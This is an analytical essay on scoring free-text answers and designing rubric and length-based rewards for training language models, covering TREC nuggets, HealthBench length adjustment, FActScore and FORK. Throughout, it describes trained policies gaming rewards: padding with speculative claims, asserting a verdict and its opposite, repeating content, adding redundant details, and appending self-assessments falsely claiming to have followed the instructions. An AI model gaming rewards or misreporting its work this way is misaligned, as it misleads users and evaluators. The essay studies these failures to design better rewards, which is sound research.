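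Counting only right answers is reasonable for ranking students, because everyone has the same reason to guess and a wrong guess harms nobody. It's less suitable for training a model whose guesses people may act on. The concern about cautious candidates also applies less directly to models, since training can change how readily a model guesses, while an exam board has to be fair to candidates as they are.

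### Credit only for a perfect answer

A stricter approach gives no partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, with 350 questions about laboratory problems. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Selecting every statement fails unless all of them are true. Selecting both a statement and its opposite always fails. Choosing at random succeeds about once in 16 attempts with four statements, and once in 1,024 with ten.

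If the model's beliefs about the statements are independent, it maximizes its chance of success under this rule by selecting exactly the statements that are more likely true than false. That chance is a product with one factor per statement. For a statement with probability p of being true, the factor is p if the model selects it and 1 − p if it leaves it out.

The drawback is that small errors lose as much credit as complete ignorance. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time gets full credit on about 66 percent of questions with four statements, but only 35 percent of those with ten. SecureBio's virology experts averaged 22.1 percent. If all the questions had seven statements and errors were independent, they would have judged about 81 percent of statements correctly, so they may have known much more than their average suggests. The August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol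 and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored above 31 percent, OpenAI's estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile.

Such strictness can also slow training, because the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer fails, even narrowly. To contribute to training, a question has to be easy enough for some of the sampled answers to be perfect.

The grouped rewards in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are only partly all-or-nothing. An answer can meet every criterion in a group and still include any number of unnecessary or false claims that no criterion forbids. The virology test prevents this because it lists every statement a model may select and marks each one true or false.

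### Which rules suit free-text answers

Most questions to a language model don't ask for a set number of points. The patient whose foot turns red wants to know why, and the question gives no reason to treat a sixth relevant point as surplus. AQA's list rule, OCR's limit and WJEC's deduction all depend on a required number, so they fit only prompts such as "Give the two most likely causes." WJEC stops deducting when many answers could be right, even though its questions still ask for a set number, which is a further reason not to apply the deduction more widely.

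Even when the number of answers is set, someone has to decide what counts as one answer. OCR leaves examiners to judge whether a second phrase on a line develops the first or is a separate response. A policy could exploit the same ambiguity by packing several guesses into one sentence, such as "a fault in the cable, the port, the charger or the battery." The judge would need an instruction to count these as four causes.

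A developer could adapt OCR's rule by having the judge read only the first 200 words or so. This would reward the policy for putting its best points early and stop rewarding it for adding more later. But the judge would miss any false or dangerous advice further down. An examiner can safely stop reading because nobody will act on the rest of the script, but a patient may act on any part of an answer.

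Rules against contradiction carry over more easily, because a developer can instruct the judge to refuse credit for a verdict if the answer also asserts the opposite, regardless of the question or the answer's length. How well this works depends on how reliably the judge notices contradictions.

"Do not accept" notes also don't need a set number. In the ankle example, the short answer earned 5 points for explaining that blood pools in the lowered foot, then wrongly added that leg veins have no valves. A note on that criterion could void the 5 points for any answer that denies the valves exist. The score would fall from 12 out of 20 to 7, or from 0.60 to 0.35. Such a note is harder to offset than a small general penalty because it removes the full credit for the point that the error undermines. But the rubric writer has to anticipate the error, which is also why specific absence-based criteria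 are hard to list in full.

A judge told to penalize errors may also mark down harmless simplifications. "Ignore" notes, which list remarks to disregard, would protect answers that contain such simplifications.

The formula that corrects for guessing can't be applied directly to free-text questions, because they have no fixed number of options and therefore no known success rate for a blind guess. A developer would have to estimate how often an added claim earns credit by luck. If one in ten does, the break-even penalty for each miss is one-ninth of the points a credited claim earns, as it would be on a test with ten options. However, unlike a wrong option on a multiple-choice test, a claim that misses the rubric can still be true and useful, so penalizing every miss would also penalize good points that the rubric writer didn't think of.

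## Scores that adjust for length

Unlike exam rules against surplus answers, a length penalty can be used with any question, because a program can count the characters in any answer. The designer can set a threshold and lower the score of any answer that exceeds it. Researchers have used versions of this idea since at least 2003, first to test question-answering systems and more recently to test chatbots on health questions and in training rewards.

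### An allowance for each fact

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search and question-answering systems. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the 2003 question-answering track had a separate score for definition questions, such as "What is mold?", which call for several facts. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the pilot that produced the scoring method, which used eight systems and 25 questions.

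A human assessor first listed the facts, called nuggets, that could belong in a good answer, and marked the vital ones. Recall was the share of the vital facts that an answer contained. Measuring precision would have meant counting every fact in an answer, which the assessors found unworkable. For example, one system wrote that the actor Christopher Reeve "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of" *Rear Window*, and it's hard to say how many facts that contains.

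The pilot therefore used length as a substitute. Each listed fact in an answer, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer answer,

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

which simplifies to allowance ÷ length. The final score combined precision (P) with recall (R), treating recall as five times as important:

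score = 26PR ÷ (25P + R)

The assessor listed six facts for Reeve, three of them vital. The answer Voorhees prints contains two of the vital facts and one of the others, so its recall is 2/3 and its allowance is 300 characters. At about 170 characters, it is within the allowance, so its precision is 1 even though two of its five fragments match nothing on the list. The table compares this answer with two invented ones. The last column shows the score if precision and recall counted equally.

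| Answer | Recall | Precision | Score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed answer, about 170 characters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Same facts, padded to 900 characters | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| All six facts in 4,000 characters | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

With the pilot's weights, padding an answer to three times its allowance lowers its score by only 0.03. A 4,000-character answer that includes the last vital fact therefore scores well above a concise one that misses it. With equal weights, the concise answer scores higher. A length penalty that looks strict can still leave exhaustive coverage as the best strategy if recall is weighted heavily enough.

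Voorhees calls length a "crude" approximation and chose the heavy weight on recall partly for that reason. The scores did agree with the assessors' general impressions of which systems were best and worst. The top system averaged 936 characters per answer and the bottom one 34. When precision counted for more, a system averaging 165 characters moved into first place, and the system with the longest answers, averaging 1,237 characters, fell to last.

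Later TREC tests kept the length allowance but reduced the weight on recall from 5 to 3, according to slides by Dang. Researchers have returned to lists of facts to grade language models. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) applies the method to systems that search for documents and write an answer from them.

### Fitting the effect of length

Another approach is to estimate how much length raises scores and remove that effect. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced in 2024, is the correction that shrank the AlpacaEval gain from checklist training. It uses a statistical model to predict the judge's choice from the models being compared, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected score is the win rate that the statistical model predicts for answers of equal length.

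OpenAI uses a simpler correction for HealthBench and its variants, which include HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. The company runs several of its models at different verbosity settings and fits a straight line to the effect of length on the score. The slope of the line becomes the penalty:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Scores run from 0 to 100. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, an answer loses 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard (a subset of difficult conversations) and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rates.

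For example, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 on HealthBench Professional with answers averaging 2,894 characters, which is 894 over the neutral length. The deduction is 1.47 × 894 ÷ 500, or 2.6 points, which gives the adjusted score of 54.0 that OpenAI reports.

Varying the verbosity of the same models is a sensible way to estimate the rate. If OpenAI had only compared different models, the line might have reflected abler models' tendency to write more. But like other controls for length, the line also includes the value of useful detail. The adjustment effectively deducts the average amount that extra text added to the scores of the models OpenAI tested. Writing more raises a model's adjusted score only if the added text raises its original score by more than that average.

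When two models answer the same questions, the rate affects their ranking but the neutral length of 2,000 characters doesn't. Changing that length to 1,000 or 3,000 would move both adjusted scores by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

### Rankings that change

In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.5 Instant has a higher raw HealthBench score than the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna, 50.9 to 50.7. Luna's answers are about 350 characters shorter, and after adjustment for length Luna scores higher, 53.3 to 51.4. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on every health test is true only of the adjusted scores.

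A 31-billion-parameter medical model, trained partly on rubric rewards, shows a much larger reversal. These are its developers' results on HealthBench Hard, for versions of the models that answer without first writing out their reasoning:

| Model | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 31-billion-parameter medical model | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
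| Medical model before its medical training | 23.0 | 18.5 |

The medical model has the highest raw score but falls to third after adjustment. The size of the deduction implies that its answers average about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Medical training raised its raw score by 18.9 points but its adjusted score by only 6.8.

Length-adjusted scores also affected how the developers trained the model. They compared rewards that add up the criteria an answer meets (explicit aggregation) with rewards based on one overall score from the judge (implicit aggregation). On HealthBench Hard, explicit aggregation led to a higher raw score, 56.2 to 50.5, but answers were about twice as long. After adjustment for length, the scores were 3.8 for explicit aggregation and 31.9 for implicit, so the developers chose implicit aggregation. They suggest that a judge giving one overall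 score stops raising it once further points in an answer no longer change the assessment, whereas a sum rises with every criterion met.

The 3.8 shouldn't be taken too literally, because a straight line that fits answers of ordinary length may not hold for much longer ones. A deduction of 52 points implies answers of about 8,700 characters, while the answers in OpenAI's published results average between 1,450 and 2,920. At the HealthBench rate, a perfect answer would score zero at about 18,700 characters.

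The same correction shows roughly how much Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gained on HealthBench from writing more. At OpenAI's rate, its gain falls from 9.6 points to 1.4. The exact figures are uncertain because the rate comes from other models. Still, a small gain fits better with the panel's slight preference for the untrained model when it judged without the rubric.

### Writing to the adjusted score

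Once a test's length penalty is published, developers can write answers to suit it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe doing so with a medical system that passes each question through a series of Google Gemini models. On HealthBench Professional, the system's answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for answers of 4,000 to 5,000. Beyond 5,000 characters, the penalty exceeded the points gained from the extra text.

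They then told the model that writes the final answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and told a checking model to trim anything over 3,000. They told both models to cut filler and introductions but keep content such as drug doses and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. But the shorter answers reduced the length penalty by about 4.7 points, so the score before the penalty must have fallen by about 3.6 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the limit removed no content that the rubrics rewarded, because slightly fewer answers scored zero (80 instead of 83). That count wouldn't change if an answer dropped from 90 to 80, and the fall in the score before the penalty suggests that some credited content was lost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell by 1.9 points. The margin of error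 is about 2.3 points, so neither result is strong evidence that the system improved or got worse.

Aiming for a shorter answer isn't necessarily gaming, since it makes a system more useful if the penalty matches what readers want. But the target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters was based on the test's scores, without input from doctors or patients. The lost 3.6 points could represent list items that nobody needed or advice that a clinician would have used.

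### Length penalties in training

A length penalty can have a greater effect in training than in testing because it changes what the policy learns to write. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the study in which length grew without limit once the penalty was gone, uses a simple one. It applies to the reasoning that the policy writes before its final answer:

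reward = outcome reward + γ × rubric score + δ × (1 − length ÷ L)

The outcome reward covers the correctness and format of the final answer, L is a reference length, and γ and δ (gamma and delta) are the weights on the rubric score and the length penalty. The rubric score favors longer reasoning, while the penalty favors shorter, and the researchers report that the length settles where the two balance.

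That balance depends on each criterion's weight. Suppose γ is 0.5, δ is 0.1, L is 1,000 tokens and a criterion carries a fifth of the rubric's weight. Meeting it adds 0.1 to the reward, and 1,000 more tokens subtract 0.1. Without lowering its expected reward, the policy can therefore add up to 1,000 tokens for a point that is certain to meet the criterion, or up to 100 for a point with a 10 percent chance. The penalty limits speculative additions, but short ones can still raise the expected reward.

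Even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers to a hard question all fail in the same way and have lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Their rewards differ only in the length penalty, so their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, however small δ is. The policy therefore learns mainly to write less on questions it can't yet answer.

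Extra credit for short answers could also reward blank ones. Taken literally, OpenAI's formula gives a blank answer 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score is 17.8. This hardly matters in a test, since nobody submits a model that returns blank answers, but in training a blank answer could get the highest score in its group on a difficult prompt.

In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) address this problem in a model that transcribes images of documents. They know the length of each page's correct transcription, so they subtract a penalty when an output is longer than that, but not when it is shorter. They found that penalizing short outputs can give an empty output a higher reward than one containing half the page. For instance, half a page might get 0.4 for its content and lose 0.5 for being short, while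 an empty output gets 0 if the formula treats it as having nothing to compare.

Instead, they multiply the scores for content by a factor between 0 and 1, which they call a gate. Multiplying can shrink the credit that an output has earned but can't push it below zero, so an empty output never overtakes a partial one this way. For a page of 2,000 characters, their formulas give these values:

| Output length (characters) | Share of content credit kept | Penalty for excess length (0 to 1) |
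|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 6,000 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

Outputs fairly close to the right length lose no credit, so cutting a few words from them doesn't raise the score. The gate also reduces credit for repetitive text, though the table doesn't show this reduction.

Before training, Rangapur and colleagues tested each part of the reward on answers built to expose flaws. In one early version, a part that had nothing to compare returned a middling score instead of zero, and an empty answer received a quarter of the total. A check on reading order had a similar flaw, because an empty sequence is trivially in order. Developers of rubric rewards could run the same kind of test with blank, padded and contradictory answers.

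In one run, the team gave penalties too much influence by rescaling every part of the reward to vary equally within a group. Penalties then had as much weight as the scores they were supposed to protect. The policy stopped using formatting altogether to avoid the penalty for wrong formatting, and its overall score fell. With an oversized length penalty, a policy could similarly learn to leave out useful warnings.

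### Where length is a poor guide

All these methods use length as a sign of padding, but a character count doesn't distinguish a needless sentence from a vital one. The false sentence in the ankle example, "Leg veins have no valves to stop this", has 38 characters. At the HealthBench rate, deleting it would raise the score by about 0.23 points, as would deleting any true sentence of the same length. The adjustment penalizes the error, but far too little to reflect the harm a false medical claim can do.

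A fixed rate is also the same for every question. A full list of the causes of chest pain for a medical student might take 4,000 characters and lose 12 points on HealthBench compared with an answer of neutral length, even if the student asked for all of it. An unneeded paragraph in a reply to someone having a heart attack loses no more points per character.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that a straight-line penalty can discourage references, caveats and warnings that apply to a particular patient. They propose leaving references and supplementary material out of the length count, and having clinicians check how quality actually varies with length, including whether the effect levels off. Using clinicians' judgments seems more useful than fitting the line more closely to rubric scores, which are biased towards answers that say more.

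A length allowance that depends on the question avoids part of the problem. TREC's allowance grew with each relevant fact, and the OCRia-1 reward uses the length of the correct transcription. Many rubrics come with a reference answer, whose length could set the allowance. The NOHARM study similarly penalized answers longer than the experts' longest reference. But a padded reference answer would leave every policy room to pad its own answers.

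The strength of a fixed penalty also varies with the rubric. At the HealthBench rate, a 100-character claim lowers the score by 0.6 points. In the five-item ankle rubric, an average item is worth 20 percent of the score, so adding the claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 3 percent chance of meeting such an item. The penalty therefore discourages almost no guessing. In the full 30-item rubric, an average item is worth about 3.3 percent, so the claim needs a chance of about 18 percent, and the penalty discourages a good deal of guessing.

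Length penalties are least effective against contradictory answers, which can be very short. In the laptop example, a policy that is 60 percent sure of its verdict gains 2 points on average by also asserting the opposite, or 10 points on a 100-point scale if the whole rubric is worth 20. At OpenAI's rate, the penalty for the added sentence, "The update did not cause the fault, so leave it installed", would be about 0.35 points on that scale. To remove the gain, the penalty would have to be nearly 30 times as high, and almost any useful explanation would then lose more points than it earned.

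## Scores that charge for unnecessary and false statements

A length penalty lowers the score as much for a vital warning as for a false sentence of the same length. A score that treats them differently has to depend on each sentence's content. Researchers do this by measuring precision, using a judge that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one. The assessors in the TREC pilot found this unworkable by hand, but a language model can do it for every answer in a training run.

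### Counting supported facts

In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues asked models for short biographies and split each one into "atomic facts", statements with one piece of information each. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58 percent. In all three systems that people checked by hand, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start, which is another reason to distrust long answers.

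FActScore doesn't measure recall, and it ignores questions that a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues point out that a model can therefore score higher by stating fewer facts. Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she got back into it. *Core* (2024) describes how a model can also raise such a score by making vague claims that are trivially true or by repeating its safest claim in other words. To prevent this, it counts only claims that are informative and distinct.

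Later measures added recall, which is hard to define when nobody can list every fact that belongs in an answer. Wei and colleagues' solution, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, is to choose a number K of supported facts that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The measure combines precision (P) and recall (R) in an F1 score:

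F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With K set at 20, an answer with five true facts and no errors has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. An answer with 20 true facts and 10 false ones has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, so the short answer scores lower despite having no errors. But any true fact counts towards K, so a detail about Mary's wardrobe raises the score as much as the explanation of how she became queen.

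### Training on one half of the score

Precision and coverage each cause trouble when a reward contains only one of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with GRPO under several rewards. One reward gave 1 point if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. Another measured only rubric coverage. A combined reward gave a weight of 0.5 to support, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to beating the original model's answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

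| Training reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The support-only reward had a stronger effect on the other model, which has 8 billion parameters. Claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and coverage fell by more than half. In early runs its answers shrank so fast that the researchers added a fixed penalty for any answer too short to judge.

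The first column of figures makes the claims under the coverage reward look less reliable than they were. If errors are independent and 21.4 percent of answers with 16 claims are error-free, each claim is right about 91 percent of the time. At that rate, only about 3 percent of answers with 36 claims would be error-free, but 9.7 percent were. The calculation is rough because the figures average over four tests. But Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less than the other measures, which fits the steady error rate that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

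By the same calculation, cutting answers from 16 claims to 11.7 would raise the share of error-free answers to about 32 percent, even if the claims were no more reliable. Roughly half of the improvement under the support-only reward could therefore come from making fewer claims.

### Rewards for clinical notes and video captions

Precision is easier to judge when the model works from a source that contains everything it should report. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each conversation. Recall was the share of those claims that a note contained, and precision was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. The reward was the F1 score multiplied by 10.

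On conversations from a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 88.6 to 90.8 percent and recall from 65.2 to 69.7 percent, so the notes became more complete without becoming less accurate. GPT-5 also preferred them for completeness and brevity. The paper's abstract also lists factuality, but its results section describes the two sets of notes as almost equal on it. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't train a model on recall alone, so their results don't show how much the precision term contributed.

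This kind of precision penalizes made-up statements but not true but unnecessary ones. If a note records what the patient said about the traffic, precision rises slightly because the conversation supports the claim.

*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives half credit to true but minor details. A judge checks each claim in a caption against the video, then looks for a matching claim in a reference caption written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. A true claim that matches the reference earns 1 point, a true claim missing from the reference earns 0.5, and a false claim earns 0. Precision is the average credit per claim.

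Extra true details can also raise recall, up to a cap equal to the number of reference claims that the caption missed. Suppose the reference has 10 claims and a caption has 12, of which six match the reference, three are true extras and three are false. The extras receive a total credit of 1.5, so precision is (6 + 1.5) ÷ 12, or 0.63. Recall includes that credit in both the numerator and the denominator, giving (6 + 1.5) ÷ (10 + 1.5), or 0.65. The reward is 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times recall, or 0.63 before a separate length penalty.

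If the policy adds 20 more true but unnecessary statements, precision falls to 0.55 and the capped recall barely changes, so the reward falls to 0.58. Without the cap, recall would rise to 0.81 and the reward would stay at about 0.63. Gao and colleagues saw policies exploit the uncapped version by adding many correct but redundant details.

On DREAM-1K, a captioning test, training on only the precision half of the reward raised precision from 31.4 to 43.1 percent but lowered recall from 38.8 to 34.6 percent. Training on only the recall half raised recall slightly, to 39.9 percent. The full reward gave the highest precision, 48.2 percent, but still lowered recall, to 36.3 percent.

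### How FORK decides what an answer needed

Ryu and colleagues use the rubric to measure precision in a reward they call FORK. A patient's question comes with no transcript or video to check the answer against, and in rubric training the rubric is the closest thing to a list of what the answer should contain.

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. It replaces pronouns so that each unit makes sense alone, and it drops greetings, headings and transitions. The judge then marks the criteria as usual and, for each criterion met, identifies which units satisfy it.

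Each of these criteria has one point of credit, which the method divides equally among its matching units. If three sentences tell the patient to call the surgeon, each gets a third of a point. A sentence that helps meet two criteria gets credit from both. This step does not use the criteria's weights.

Next, the judge sets a threshold, the minimum credit a unit needs to count as necessary in this answer. It receives the question, the units and their credits, but not the rubric. A question that calls for a long list justifies a low threshold, because many items may share the credit for one criterion. The judge also discards any unit that passes the threshold but only repeats an earlier one.

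A separate check covers factual correctness, and one wrong claim makes the whole unit incorrect. Hedged claims are held to the same standard because, under the instructions, a sentence with "may" or "often" still asserts that an effect is real. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The ankle answer, for example, met three criteria: it explained that blood pools in the lowered foot, advised the patient to tell the surgeon, and avoided advice that conflicts with the surgeon's instructions. The whole answer meets the last criterion, so all three of its sentences share the credit for it.

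| Sentence | Credit | Necessary at a threshold of 0.5? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity makes blood pool in the foot | 1.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Leg veins have no valves | 0.33 | No | No |
| Mention the colour to your surgeon | 1.33 | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three sentences count, so precision is 0.67. Coverage is 0.60, as before.

### Combining precision with coverage

FORK combines precision (P) and coverage (R) in an F-score:

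F = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

Setting β (beta) to 1 weights precision and coverage equally and gives the usual F1. A higher β gives more weight to coverage. With β at 1, the ankle answer scores 0.63. Deleting the false sentence raises the score to 0.75, whereas the standard reward stays at 0.60.

Suppose that, in a task that calls for longer answers, a concise answer has a precision of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.6, while a padded one has a precision of 0.3 and a coverage of 0.7. The standard reward favors the padded answer. FORK favors the concise one because its F1 score is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the padded answer.

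A simple average of precision and coverage would be easier to exploit than F1. An answer with one correct, necessary sentence might have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1, for an average of 0.55. An answer with a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.6 has the same average, though it is far more useful. Their F1 scores are 0.18 and 0.55. When Ryu and colleagues trained a policy on the average, its coverage was 26.2 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for a policy trained on F1.

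The F-score also penalizes speculative additions. Suppose the concise answer has 10 units, eight of which count, and the rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight. Adding an eleventh sentence that doesn't count lowers F1 by about 0.028, while adding a correct one that meets another criterion raises it by about the same amount. A speculative sentence therefore needs about an even chance of meeting another criterion to be worth adding. Under the standard reward, any chance above zero is enough.

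This deterrent weakens as padding builds up. If the padded answer has 40 units, of which 12 count, another useless sentence lowers the score by only 0.007, while a successful one raises it by 0.023. A 24 percent chance of success is then enough to justify adding a sentence.

### Results on medical and science questions

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the RubricHub medical questions, using a different reward in each run. GPT-5.4 measured coverage and precision on test questions. It also compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, using the rubric-free prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues.

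| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two universal criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage with heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
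| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F1, judge asked directly about necessity | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long as those under the standard reward. The improvement in win rate reported in the paper's abstract, from 10.6 to 68.0 percent, is over OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. The standard reward's win rate was 3.1 percent. With β at 1.25, FORK matched the standard reward's coverage of 35.8 percent with answers still less than half as long.

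In the ratings behind these preferences, the untrained model averaged 4.90 on the seven-point scale for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 for the model trained with the standard reward and 4.81 for the one trained with FORK. FORK therefore prevented most of the damage to accuracy but didn't make the model more accurate than before training. It also raised rated completeness to 5.73, compared with 5.34 for the standard reward, although FORK's rubric coverage was lower.

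Some of the extra length under the standard reward was repetition. One user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether any cough medicine would help. The policy answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then began again with a section of additional notes. It signed off at least twice more, and later sections listed many of the same medicines. Meeting the same criterion again doesn't count twice, so repetition helps the policy only if each new attempt has a chance of meeting a criterion that the earlier ones missed.

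FORK's advantage carried over to other tests. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 rated the FORK policy's answers above the untrained model's on 74.1 percent of prompts, compared with 7.1 percent for the policy trained with the standard reward. The two policies had nearly equal coverage. In science, where the researchers set β to 1.25, FORK's win rate was 61.5 percent on the RubricHub test questions, against 38.6 percent for the standard reward. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, the win rates were 67.1 percent for FORK and 16.1 percent for the standard reward, but FORK lost more coverage, scoring 58.9 percent against 64.4 percent.

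### A second judge prompt

Win rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge, and the first prompt covers much the same qualities that FORK rewards. The researchers therefore repeated the medical comparison with a different rubric-free prompt. FORK won 84.8 percent of comparisons with β at 1 and 89.3 percent with β at 1.25.

The second prompt seems to penalize long answers far less. One variant of FORK, in which the judge measured precision with criteria written for each question before training, produced answers averaging 6,748 characters. Its win rate rose from 20.7 percent under the first prompt to 88.6 percent under the second. Asking the judge directly about necessity did about as well as FORK's credit system, at 84.6 percent.

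Ryu and colleagues left the coverage rewards out of this second test because those rewards had done so badly in the first. But a prompt that can raise another method's win rate by 68 points might also have favored the standard reward. The second test shows that FORK's answers beat the untrained model's under both prompts, but not that they would still beat the standard reward's by a wide margin.

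### Simpler changes to the reward

The easiest alternative is to add the same criteria to every rubric. The researchers added two, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate rose only from 3.1 to 4.3 percent, probably because these items are scored yes or no. If all 16 sampled answers to a prompt contain some padding, they all fail the item, and it has no effect on the advantages. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a single criterion for staying on topic recovered some of the lost appropriateness, so wording and weight may also matter.

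Giving more weight to absence-based criteria didn't help on HealthBench, where the resulting policy won 6.3 percent of comparisons, slightly less than under the standard reward. The judge could raise the weight of such a criterion to several times its original value when a violation seemed serious. But the RubricHub rubrics contain few of these criteria, and raising the weight of an existing item can't penalize an error that no item mentions.

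Holistic preference is a stronger alternative to FORK. The judge compares the policy's answer with the untrained model's, considering rubric coverage, correctness and necessity together, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy trained with this reward came within three points of FORK's win rate on the medical questions and scored slightly higher on HealthBench under the second prompt, 89.4 to 88.6 percent. But its coverage rose by only 4.9 points over the untrained model, compared with 9.9 for FORK.

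Holistic preference is also much simpler to run than FORK. It requires one comparison per answer, while FORK has separate steps for splitting the answer, marking the criteria, matching units, setting the threshold and checking facts. With 16 answers per prompt, FORK needs at least 80 requests to a language model, compared with 16 for holistic preference. A developer who cares more about overall quality than about meeting every criterion could reasonably choose holistic preference.

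### Telling the judge not to credit long lists

Developers can also change what the judge accepts as coverage. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tell their judge not to treat a longer list as stronger coverage if its items are repetitive, generic, irrelevant, unsupported or inaccurate. The judge should raise a score for extra content only if that content is correct, relevant and useful, and shouldn't mark an answer down for being brief.

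These instructions apply to qualities that the judge grades from 0 to 100. The judge marks strict requirements, such as a word limit, as met or not met. The reward is the number of strict requirements met plus a fraction, always below 1, for the graded qualities. An answer that meets three requirements and averages 50 on the graded qualities gets about 3.5. Even perfect grades couldn't lift it to 4, so extra material can't make up for breaking a requirement.

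In the expected-gain formula, an instruction to ignore repetitive items lowers p, the chance that such an item earns credit, but leaves the penalty v at zero. The policy gains nothing by adding a tenth version of the same advice, but loses nothing either unless the judge lowers the grade for it. The instruction should therefore slow the growth of padding more than it shortens answers that are already padded.

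Policies trained with this judge rarely added empty closing text. At most 23 of their 541 answers on an instruction-following test ended with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 133 for a policy trained with a rival rubric judge. Of those 133, 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. However, no test isolates the effect of the instruction about lists, and Liu and Wang also wrote their rubrics differently and let the judge run code to count words and letters.

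### Useful points that the rubric leaves out

FORK's measure of necessity has the same gaps as the rubric. Under the instructions for setting the threshold, a unit that earns no credit is never necessary. Yet Ryu and colleagues acknowledge in the prompt for another variant that such units can include "relevant points the rubric did not ask for".

Suppose the writer of the ankle rubric had forgotten the item on warning signs. The answer's two correct sentences would then earn 12 of 15 points, with a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. If the policy added a sentence about the signs of a blood clot, precision would fall to 0.67 and F1 to 0.73. The added warning would not change the standard reward, but FORK would give the policy a reason to remove it.

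The average ratings don't suggest that this happened often. FORK's answers scored higher than the untrained model's for safety (6.06 to 5.46) and for completeness. Long rubrics also make it less likely that an important point is missing. But a policy could drop a rare, vital warning without changing an average much. Half credit for correct units that match no criterion, as in the captioning reward, would reduce the penalty for including them, even when they are harmless padding.

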